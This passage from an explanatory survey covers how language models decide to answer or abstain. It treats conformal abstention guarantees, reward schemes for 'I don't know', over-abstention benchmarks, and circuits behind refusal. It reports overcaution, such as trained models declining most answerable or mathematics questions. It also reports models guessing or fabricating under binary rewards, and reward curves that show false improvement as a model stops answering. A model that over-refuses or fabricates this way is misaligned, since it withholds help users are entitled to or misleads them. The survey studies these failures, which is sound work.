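Dong and Shinnou's experiments also depart from their proof. The proof uses a union-bound correction over a list of thresholds fixed in advance, but the experiments omit it. Dong and Shinnou justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction because it tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. But their algorithm tries every score in the calibration set and continues after failures, so neither the union-bound argument nor fixed-sequence testing applies to it. The measured error rates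 were still mostly within the limits.

### Fixing coverage and improving the score

A designer can also fix the coverage and ask how accurate the answers will be. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*. They argue that accuracy among the answers given is a more useful measure than Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' because anyone can see whether the system answered.

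Suppose there are 999 calibration questions, the model gets 600 right, and the designer wants 50% coverage. The threshold is then the 500th lowest uncertainty score. If 420 of the 500 accepted answers are right, observed accuracy is 84%, and Xu and colleagues' formula gives a lower bound of 83.8%. The margin is small because the formula uses the model's accuracy on the calibration set, 600/999, as its true accuracy. That figure will sometimes be too high, so the bound is not a safe limit for any one calibration set. For the same counts, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 81%.

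Xu and colleagues also introduced a new score, based on how the model's internal vector changes from layer to layer as it produces each token. The parts of a transformer called MLP blocks store much of its factual knowledge. The researchers measured how much these blocks contributed to the vector, how far the vector turned, and whether it ended close to the typical direction for right answers. They then calculated Mahalanobis distances to examples of right and wrong answers, and trained a classifier to combine these distances with the token probabilities.

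They tested the score on three small open models and six question sets. For Gemma 3 4B, it had the highest AUROC on all six. Its AUROC was 0.71 on the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 0.56 for the best of eight other scores, and 0.86 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.70. On CommonsenseQA the gain was much smaller, from 0.71 to 0.72. The score needs many labels, since 80% of the examples went into building it before calibration began. Under conformal abstention, an average of 25% of the answers given were still wrong, the lowest error rate of the methods compared.

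### An average over similar questions

All of these guarantees are marginal, which means they describe an average over questions like those in the calibration set. They give no probability that a particular answer is true. Suppose 90% of the accepted answers in a calibration set are to easy questions, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are to hard ones, with an error rate of 30%. The average is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%,

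which meets a 5% limit. But a user who asks a hard question and gets an answer faces a 30% chance of error. If half of the accepted answers later come from hard questions, the average rises to 16%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

Quotations from the Qur'an and Hadith could cause the same problem. In another part of the competition, systems judged whether quotations were accurate. The team that did best at correcting quotations judged 90% of the verses correctly but only 77% of the Hadiths. An error limit set on a mixture of the two may not hold for someone who asks only about Hadith. It may also fail for quotations from a new chatbot that makes different mistakes from the original six.

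The experiments by Dong and Shinnou and by Xu and colleagues did not test this weakness, because both teams drew calibration and test questions at random from the same collection, which makes the questions exchangeable by design. Chatbot users choose their own questions, and those change with the news and with what the chatbot can do.

Wrong labels also weaken the guarantee, because it limits only the errors that the marking method detects. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 Temporal Sequences answers by hand and found that a common measure of word overlap had misjudged 45 of them. They then asked Gemini how similar each answer was to the reference, and chose a cut-off that misjudged only four of the 100. They calculated that the true error rate could still be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured rate on average, so a measured rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 15%.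 *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) proposes setting the marking cut-off and the abstention threshold together from a single calibration set.

Dong and Shinnou's TriviaQA labels were probably too lenient. The researchers counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity to the reference was at least 0.6, but a fabricated answer can differ from the right one by a single letter or digit. By this standard, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 11.5% of questions. Zong and colleagues found that the slightly older Llama 3 8B was wrong on 43% of its TriviaQA answers. Differences in the prompts and the selection of questions are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

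If the questions change, the most direct remedy is to label a new sample and reset the threshold. A designer can also set separate thresholds for groups such as verses and Hadiths, but each group then needs its own 299 flawless answers for a 1% limit. A detector for unfamiliar text could first reject some of the new questions. The calibration questions must then pass through the same detector, which will not detect when familiar hard questions become more common.

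In 2020, Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang studied abstention on questions from outside a model's training domain. They trained a second model to predict the first one's errors. It predicted them better when its training data included some unfamiliar questions, even if those came from a different domain than the test questions. This training can improve the ranking of answers, but it does not restore the guarantee, which still depends on calibration questions that resemble the new ones.

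*Knowing When to Abstain* tests models on medical multiple-choice questions, using conformal prediction and deliberately altered questions. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain improved safety far more than altering the questions did, while larger models and more advanced prompts helped little.

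## Training models to say "I don't know"

Most of the methods described so far filter a model's answers without changing the model. Training can instead change when the model itself declines to answer. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model generated several replies to each question, a program scored them, and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned −1, and "I don't know" earned r points, a value they varied between runs.

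### A reward for abstaining

Zong and colleagues used the same scoring in their prompts, so the same threshold applies. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the probability of being right, is above (1 + r)/2. This threshold is 25% at r = −0.5, 50% at r = 0 and 65% at r = 0.3. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at r = −0.5 a model has nothing to gain from abstaining on a four-option question.

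Jha and colleagues trained two small chat models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, on about 8,000 questions. The table shows results for MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option.

| Model | r | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | before training | – | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
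| Granite | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| Granite | 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen | before training | – | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| Qwen | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards, from about −0.25 to 0.3, consistently reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, but the table supports a weaker claim. For Qwen, only r = 0.3 clearly reduced wrong answers compared with the untrained model given the same fifth option. It removed 17 wrong answers and 17 right ones per 100 questions, and selective risk fell from 29% to 18%. At r = 0, Qwen lost about ten right answers and avoided almost no errors. The test set had only about 100 questions, so a figure near 50%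 has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

The two models probably reacted so differently because Qwen was more accurate. Without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen got 67.5%. Answering everything would therefore earn Granite −6 points per 100 questions and Qwen 35. Declining everything would earn either model 0 points at r = 0 and 30 at r = 0.3, which is better than answering everything for Granite but worse for Qwen at both settings. The best policy is to answer only the questions above the threshold, but training does not always produce it.

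### How training collapses

A model can learn to always answer because abstention earns too little reward, or because it never tries abstaining. Jha and colleagues found the second problem with Granite on MATH, a set of hard, open-ended problems. Before training, the model replied "I don't know" to 0.03% of the problems, although the prompt allowed it. The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of replies to each question, here eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Only about one group in 400 would contain an "I don't know", so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with r = −0.25, Granite answered every problem, getting 66% right and 34% wrong.

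They tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reward training with r = −0.5, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. Jha and colleagues point out that this halves the original model's wrong answers while lowering accuracy by about ten points. But a better comparison is with the version that never declined, which gave 31 more right answers per 100 problems and only 8 more wrong ones. Its selective risk was also lower, at 34% compared with 43%, so training that improved the model's mathematics made its answers more reliable than training it to abstain did.

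Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, worked out how the opposite collapse happens. In their analysis, a model answers with probability a, which depends on an internal score v through an S-shaped curve. Training pushes v in proportion to

a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

Here m is the average number of points for answering, and v₀ is the score before training. The term with β is a common safeguard that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. If m is negative, v falls and the model answers less often. The factor a(1 − a) then shrinks, from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. This factor multiplies both the reward and the safeguard, so once a model has nearly stopped answering, training does almost nothing to make it start again.

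Abstaining more often would do no harm if the model did so only on questions it usually gets wrong. But the model uses the same network for every question, so a general tendency to answer less spreads from hard questions to easy ones. Che and colleagues proved that the collapse would not occur if every question had its own score. They also showed that the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so someone watching the reward curve would see what looked like steady improvement.

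The researchers reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a mix of easy and hard trivia questions on which answering everything loses points. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7B model also collapsed by the tenth step, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

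GRPO adds another distortion because it divides each reply's advantage over the group average by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose seven of eight replies are "I don't know", worth 0, and the eighth is wrong. With a penalty of 1, the wrong answer's adjusted score is −√7, or about −2.6. A penalty of 9 gives the same score, because the wrong answer's distance from the average and the spread both grow ninefold. Once a model rarely answers, every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50% whatever the designer intended.

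### What unfamiliar examples teach

Earlier attempts to teach abstention used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested a model once on each training question. If its answer was right, they added "I am sure" to the reference answer, and if not, "I am unsure". They then fine-tuned the model on the labelled answers. In a variant, they replaced the reference answer with an expression of uncertainty when the model had been wrong. A single attempt is a crude test of knowledge, because a model can guess correctly or make a mistake on something it knows. In another version, they asked each question ten times and labelled the half with the most varied answers "unsure". Models trained this way were generally better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than those trained with the original method.

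On three sets of unanswerable questions, R-Tuned models declined to answer 87% to 99%, compared with 1% to 35% for models with ordinary fine-tuning. However, because every question was unanswerable, a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. Results were mixed on factual questions from unfamiliar domains. Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are right. R-Tuning raised it from 64% to 77% for LLaMA 13B but lowered it from 78% to 75% for LLaMA 7B.

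Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explained why the choice of labels matters. If a model has already learned where a person was born, fine-tuning on a question about their birthplace can strengthen that association. If it hasn't, the model can still reduce its training error by producing the kind of answer that usually follows such questions. It learns to make a "blind guess", in this case to respond to an unfamiliar name with a plausible city, even if the training answers are accurate.

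Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In the training data, the right answer to unfamiliar questions was B half the time and C the other half, while the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C, whatever the right answer was.

They then fine-tuned the model on trivia. When they trained it on the true answer to every question, it gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When they labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", it instead declined more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at similar rates. This is a reason to be wary of the random labels that Jha and colleagues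 used, which can get a model to try abstaining but don't show it when to do so.

The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning. When a right answer scored +2 and both a wrong answer and abstaining scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0 instead, it learned to abstain on them. Under the second scheme, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if 2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 60%, where p is the probability that the answer is right.

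*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of new facts in the fine-tuning data to measure their effect. Models learned new facts much more slowly than facts that matched their existing knowledge, and their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as they learned the new ones. Research cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests this may happen because newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

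### The hallucination tax

Reward training for mathematics can encourage guessing even when it teaches no new facts. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" never earns more than a guess. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the consequences on problems that have no answer. Before reward training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it declined 8%, although every prompt told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. (*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models do badly on unanswerable questions more generally.)

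Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to create training examples by altering competition problems so that they no longer had an answer. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. The altered version doesn't give the first number in the list, so the answer can't be determined. A model with ordinary reward training assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

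They then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares models after ordinary reward training with models trained on this mixture.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable word problems | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
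| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model barely learned to decline until altered problems made up 30% of the training data. At 50%, however, Qwen2.5 7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. A manual check also found that about 13% of o3-mini's alterations had not produced a proper unanswerable problem, so the labels were imperfect.

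This reward teaches a model to recognise faulty questions, which is different from recognising its own ignorance. If a problem has an answer but is too hard for the model, "I don't know" still earns nothing, while a guess might earn a point. The factual questions in the table are similarly faulty, such as "Where are all aliens located?" Shi and colleagues did not test answerable factual questions, so a refusal rate of 99% could partly reflect a general reluctance to answer anything outside mathematics.

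### TruthRL and RLCR

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to decline questions it cannot answer, whether or not an answer exists. It uses the same scheme as Jha and colleagues, with r = 0. If a group of responses to a question contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely. If the group also contains enough right answers, abstaining scores below average and becomes less likely. The model therefore learns which questions to decline from how well it does on them, so nobody has to label the ones it doesn't know.

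The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with search results in the prompt.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Abstaining scored as wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| r = −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 32% |
| r = 0 (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| r = 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 24% |

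Raising r, the reward for abstaining, from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 per 100 questions and right answers by only 1.1. Raising it further to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 but right answers by 6.1, so most of the added abstentions replaced right answers. Wei and colleagues describe the neutral reward (r = 0) as the best balance, judging by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. That measure, like the neutral reward, gives an abstention zero points. If each abstention were worth half a point, r = 0.5 would score higher, with 51.6 points per 100 questions compared with 49.2 for r = 0.

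Llama did not collapse at r = 0 as Granite did. With search results, it gave more right answers than wrong ones before training, so answering everything already earned points. Without search results, its average score started slightly below zero, but it still answered 55% of the questions after training, so a negative starting average can lead to collapse but doesn't always.

*TIAR* (2026) notes that the neutral reward always sets the threshold at 50% and proposes one that varies with difficulty. Abstaining earns 1 point when all of the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. But the break-even point is still 50%, where an attempt and an abstention are both worth 0. The new reward changes only the size of the incentive on either side of that point.

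Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, took a different approach, called RLCR, that leaves the threshold open. The model always answers and also states its confidence q. Its reward is

R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score from the section on stated confidence, turned into a penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

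p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. When q = p, the average reward is p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

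Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with an honest 60% confidence would earn −0.24 on average, while an answer the model knows to be false, stated with 0% confidence, would earn 0. Damani and colleagues point out that log loss, another common scoring rule, can still reward deliberate errors even when a right answer earns a point. The honest 60% answer would then earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, still less than the 0 for a deliberate error. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1, the value of a right answer.

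They trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reward training. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Measure | HotpotQA, ordinary | HotpotQA, RLCR | Other sets, ordinary | Other sets, RLCR |
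|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made it moderately useful with almost no loss of accuracy, and the ranking of answers by confidence carried over to other subjects. Calibration carried over less well, so a designer would have to use labelled questions to adjust the threshold for each new subject.

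TruthRL and RLCR suit different uses. TruthRL trains a model to decline by itself, with a threshold fixed during training. With RLCR, a program outside the model decides when to decline, so a hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different thresholds. RLCR also prevents the model from learning to decline every question, because it has to answer all of them during training. Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward with more weight on right answers, because p² hardly changes when p is close to zero, so a model gains little reward by improving on very hard questions. With double weight, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 78% to 81% of questions after training, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they read its confidence from its internal vectors, so they did not test confidence that the model states in its output.

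### Measuring over-abstention

Over-abstention is hard to measure because nobody sees the answers a model withholds. The most direct method is to make the model answer anyway, as Che and colleagues did with Qwen, and Zong and colleagues did with GPT-5 mini. A simpler measure is the share of answerable questions a model attempts, but it also penalizes a model for declining questions it would have got wrong.

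Some measures don't penalise a model for declining too many questions. Jha and colleagues report "abstention recall", the number of abstentions divided by the total of abstentions and wrong answers. Granite scored 100% on it at r = 0.3, where it declined every question.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often models decline unanswerable questions and how often they attempt answerable ones. It used 300 unanswerable and 700 answerable questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The unanswerable ones concern features that the game's makers added after the cut-off date of the supplied documents. Two of the models tested were trained with Trust-Align, a method that teaches models to answer only from documents and to decline otherwise. The 3B model declined 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36% before this training, but attempted only 44% of the answerable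 ones. The 7B model's results were almost the same. Every other model attempted at least 73% of the answerable questions.

The 3B version declined 395 answerable questions. The model it was built from scored 43% on those, which implies that it scored about 57% on the questions the trained version attempted. The trained version therefore tended to decline somewhat harder questions, but it also declined many that the original model could answer. Accuracy over all answerable questions fell from 49% to 23%. DeclineCraft differs from what Trust-Align was designed for, since it also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. This difference explains only part of the loss, because the standard search found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions.

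The same test included *Abstain-R1* (2026), a 3B model trained with reinforcement learning to decline and explain what information is missing. It declined 88% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73% of the answerable ones. But the original model, given the same prompt template, already declined 76% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 76% of the answerable ones, so much of the apparent effect of training came from the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, also declined 88% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 79% of the answerable ones without this specialised training.

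Training labels are a common cause of over-abstention. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite in the style of R-Tuning, after which about 60% of its replies were "I don't know". They believe that reward training could not undo the damage. In their own version of R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues used a stricter test, labelling a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. Even careful labels may not be enough, as *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention fine-tuning can make models either too cautious or still too willing to invent answers. It builds its training labels from the model's internal beliefs.

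Over-abstention can also go unnoticed until a model is tested on a different subject from the one it was trained on. Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG's factual questions and then tested them on school mathematics. The original model got 83% of the problems right. After R-Tuning, it declined 91% and got 2% right. Some of these refusals may have been justified, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions cut accuracy in mathematics to 16%. The model trained with TruthRL declined only 3% of the problems and got 85% right.

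Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. That now looks too optimistic for supervised fine-tuning. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites research in which abstention learned this way transferred poorly to new domains and models. The results for TruthRL and RLCR are more encouraging. Both methods score the model on its current answers, so the training signal changes as the model improves, whereas R-Tuning's labels reflect what the model could answer before training began.

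## Inside the decision to answer or decline

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, when it declines to answer. They found that the model declined by default, and answered when internal signals of a familiar subject suppressed that default.

The researchers described the model's internal activity in terms of features, which are patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as basketball or first names. To explain a particular word in a reply, they traced how the active features strengthened or weakened one another and changed that word's probability.

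### Three kinds of name

The first of the names, Michael Batkin, was unfamiliar to the model. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, it replied with an apology that it could find no record of such a sports figure. Features related to sport still promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so it is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen its activation further.

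When the prompt was about Michael Jordan, features specific to the basketball player activated features that represent known subjects and known answers. Those features suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

In the third case, the model fabricated an answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were active, though less than for Jordan. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name without linking it to a paper he wrote, and recognition was enough to prevent a refusal. When the researchers asked about Josh Batson, a less famous member of their own team, the model declined to answer.

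To test this account, they changed the features directly:

- Strengthening the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
- Doing the same for Batson made it invent a paper.
- Weakening them for Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified".
- Weakening them a lot for Karpathy eventually produced a refusal.

In one test, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity to have an effect, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

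### An earlier search in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature by

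separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it.

Each feature's score is the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do, so a feature that is active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. Reversing the subtraction finds features that respond to unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues chose the features that worked best across all four types of name. One responded to "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

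They changed the model's behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the internal vector:

new vector = old vector + α × direction.

On 100 questions about unknown names, steering Gemma 2 2B with the "unknown" feature made it decline almost every time. Steering with the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it declined to discuss without steering. The interventions were strong, with each addition about twice as long as the vector it modified, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models tested.

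The "unknown" feature also reduced how much later parts of the network drew on the name, which is how they normally retrieve facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the model before chat training, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to refusal.

The model's statements about its own knowledge did not reflect that signal well. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, song or city, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. A different feature, associated with undisclosed or uncertain information, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

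Models do not always decline to answer when they are asked about an unknown name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four chat models on made-up subjects and found that they often supplied an answer. Some relations between a subject and a fact are close to linear, meaning that roughly the same simple transformation leads from any subject to its answer. The closer a relation was to linear, the more often the models fabricated an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The proposed explanation is that the relation alone gives the model a plausible answer, which hides its lack of information about the subject.

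### The commit-abstain margin

A model can also recognise the subject of a question that has no answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such questions in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They use the term "unsupported commitment" for cases where a model answers despite internal signs that the question is unanswerable.

They measured a model's leaning just before its first word. They drew up a list of 17 tokens that tend to open a refusal, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and treated the rest of the vocabulary as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

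Δ = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token.

These are the raw scores before softmax, so the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is e to the power Δ. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on an unanswerable question, which made the best answering token about 26 times as likely as the best abstaining one. A margin below zero means the best abstaining token is more likely.

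The first token is a crude guide to whether the model will answer or decline, since "I" can also begin an answer such as "I think it was 1998". But the sign of the margin matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began like an answer and then declined.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about things nobody knows, such as future events. In SQuAD 2.0, they come with a passage that does not contain the answer. In MuSiQue, they require several documents, one of which is missing.

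The margin separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.91 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. The models therefore distinguished the two kinds of question to some extent, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The models also leaned towards declining 29% of the answerable questions, so they erred in both directions. Qwen 3.5 9B would have answered 11% of the unanswerable questions and declined 45% of the answerable ones. Ministral 3 14B would have answered 36% of the unanswerable questions and declined 9% of the answerable ones. Both ranked the questions fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.88 for Ministral, but a cut-off at zero was too strict for Qwen and too lenient for Ministral.

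### Finding the components that matter

A transformer builds up its final vector by addition. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, and each of these components adds its output to a running total. The margin is therefore also a sum, apart from a constant:

Δ = constant + contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + …

If the early components contribute +4, the later ones −1.5 and the constant is zero, the margin is +2.5 and the model answers.

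Components also affect one another, so a list of contributions does not show which ones matter. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave each component on a shortlist a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They adjusted the gates in three steps while leaving the model itself unchanged:

1. They tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
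2. Starting from that result, they continued the tuning with added pressure to open every gate. They called a component abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed.
3. They went back to the result of the first step and added pressure to close every gate instead. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open.

Components whose gates simply followed the pressure were irrelevant. The rest made up the commit-abstain circuit, which contained 2% to 12% of a model's components (median 5.2%). The shortlists had only 72 to 87 components, which limited the circuit's possible size, but quadrupling the shortlist for three of the models added at most two components of either type.

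The contributions followed a similar course in each model. Over the first 80% of the layers, they added up in favour of answering, whether or not the model went on to decline. The total then dropped sharply when the model correctly declined. When it wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell, but not below zero. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that commitment to answering builds up early and the later correction is often too weak.

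Their names for the two types of component are less reliable. The gating method compares a component's contribution on answerable and unanswerable questions, but does not account for whether that contribution favours answering. In their worked example, one component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It favours answering in both cases, but the method labels it abstention-promoting. A component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 1.5 on unanswerable ones would be a useful warning signal, but the method would label it commitment-promoting.

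This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components made the models decline less often, when it should have made them decline more. Removal switched 32% of all cases from declining to answering and only 3% the other way. It also lowered AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components. These components therefore help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, whatever their overall effect on the margin.

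Nguyen and colleagues also multiplied the components' outputs. Tripling the abstention-promoting ones cut wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, and tripling the commitment-promoting ones cut wrong refusals from 32% to 21%. Multiplying by 1,000 cut wrong refusals to about 1% but wrong answers only to 26%. They take this imbalance as evidence that the abstention signal is inherently weak. However, such a large multiplication outweighs everything else in the vector, and because only 17 tokens in the vocabulary are abstaining ones, a scrambled output will usually favour an answering token.

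### A classifier that reads the circuit

When the model adds up the contributions of individual components, it loses information they contain. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable. This network needs labelled questions, as do the correctness probes that Phillips and colleagues combined with semantic entropy.

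On the half of the questions kept for testing, the sign of the margin gave the right decision 69.2% of the time, and the classifier did so 81.4% of the time. A network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit reached only 69.4%, so the choice of components mattered. HaMI, an existing classifier that uses the model's full internal vectors, reached 79.2%.

Wrong refusals fell from 32% to 13%, but wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell much less. The table shows both error rates, calculated from the published accuracy and recall figures and averaged over the ten models.

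| Question set | Unanswerable but answered, margin | Unanswerable but answered, classifier | Answerable but declined, margin | Answerable but declined, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| All three | 30% | 24% | 32% | 13% |

On KUQ, the classifier greatly reduced both kinds of error, but on MuSiQue it more than doubled the share of unanswerable questions that got an answer. It was therefore a clear success as a defence against fabrication on only one of the three sets, although a stricter cut-off would reduce errors and lose some of the recovered answers. Part of the overall gain may also come from fitting the classifier's cut-off to labelled data, since the comparison left the margin's cut-off at zero.

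The classifier beat the margin for all ten models on two question sets it had not seen. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and it improved decisions there too. Across all twelve models and both new sets, the average gain was 6.9 points.

Some of the "unanswerable" labels are debatable. One KUQ question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, which counted as an unsupported commitment, although many doctors would probably say the same. In a SQuAD 2.0 passage, many of the Labour party's key figures lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament, and the question is "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" Ministral 3 3B answered that Labour's key figures did not return. This also counted as an error, although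 the answer corrects the question's false premise.

### Abstention directions

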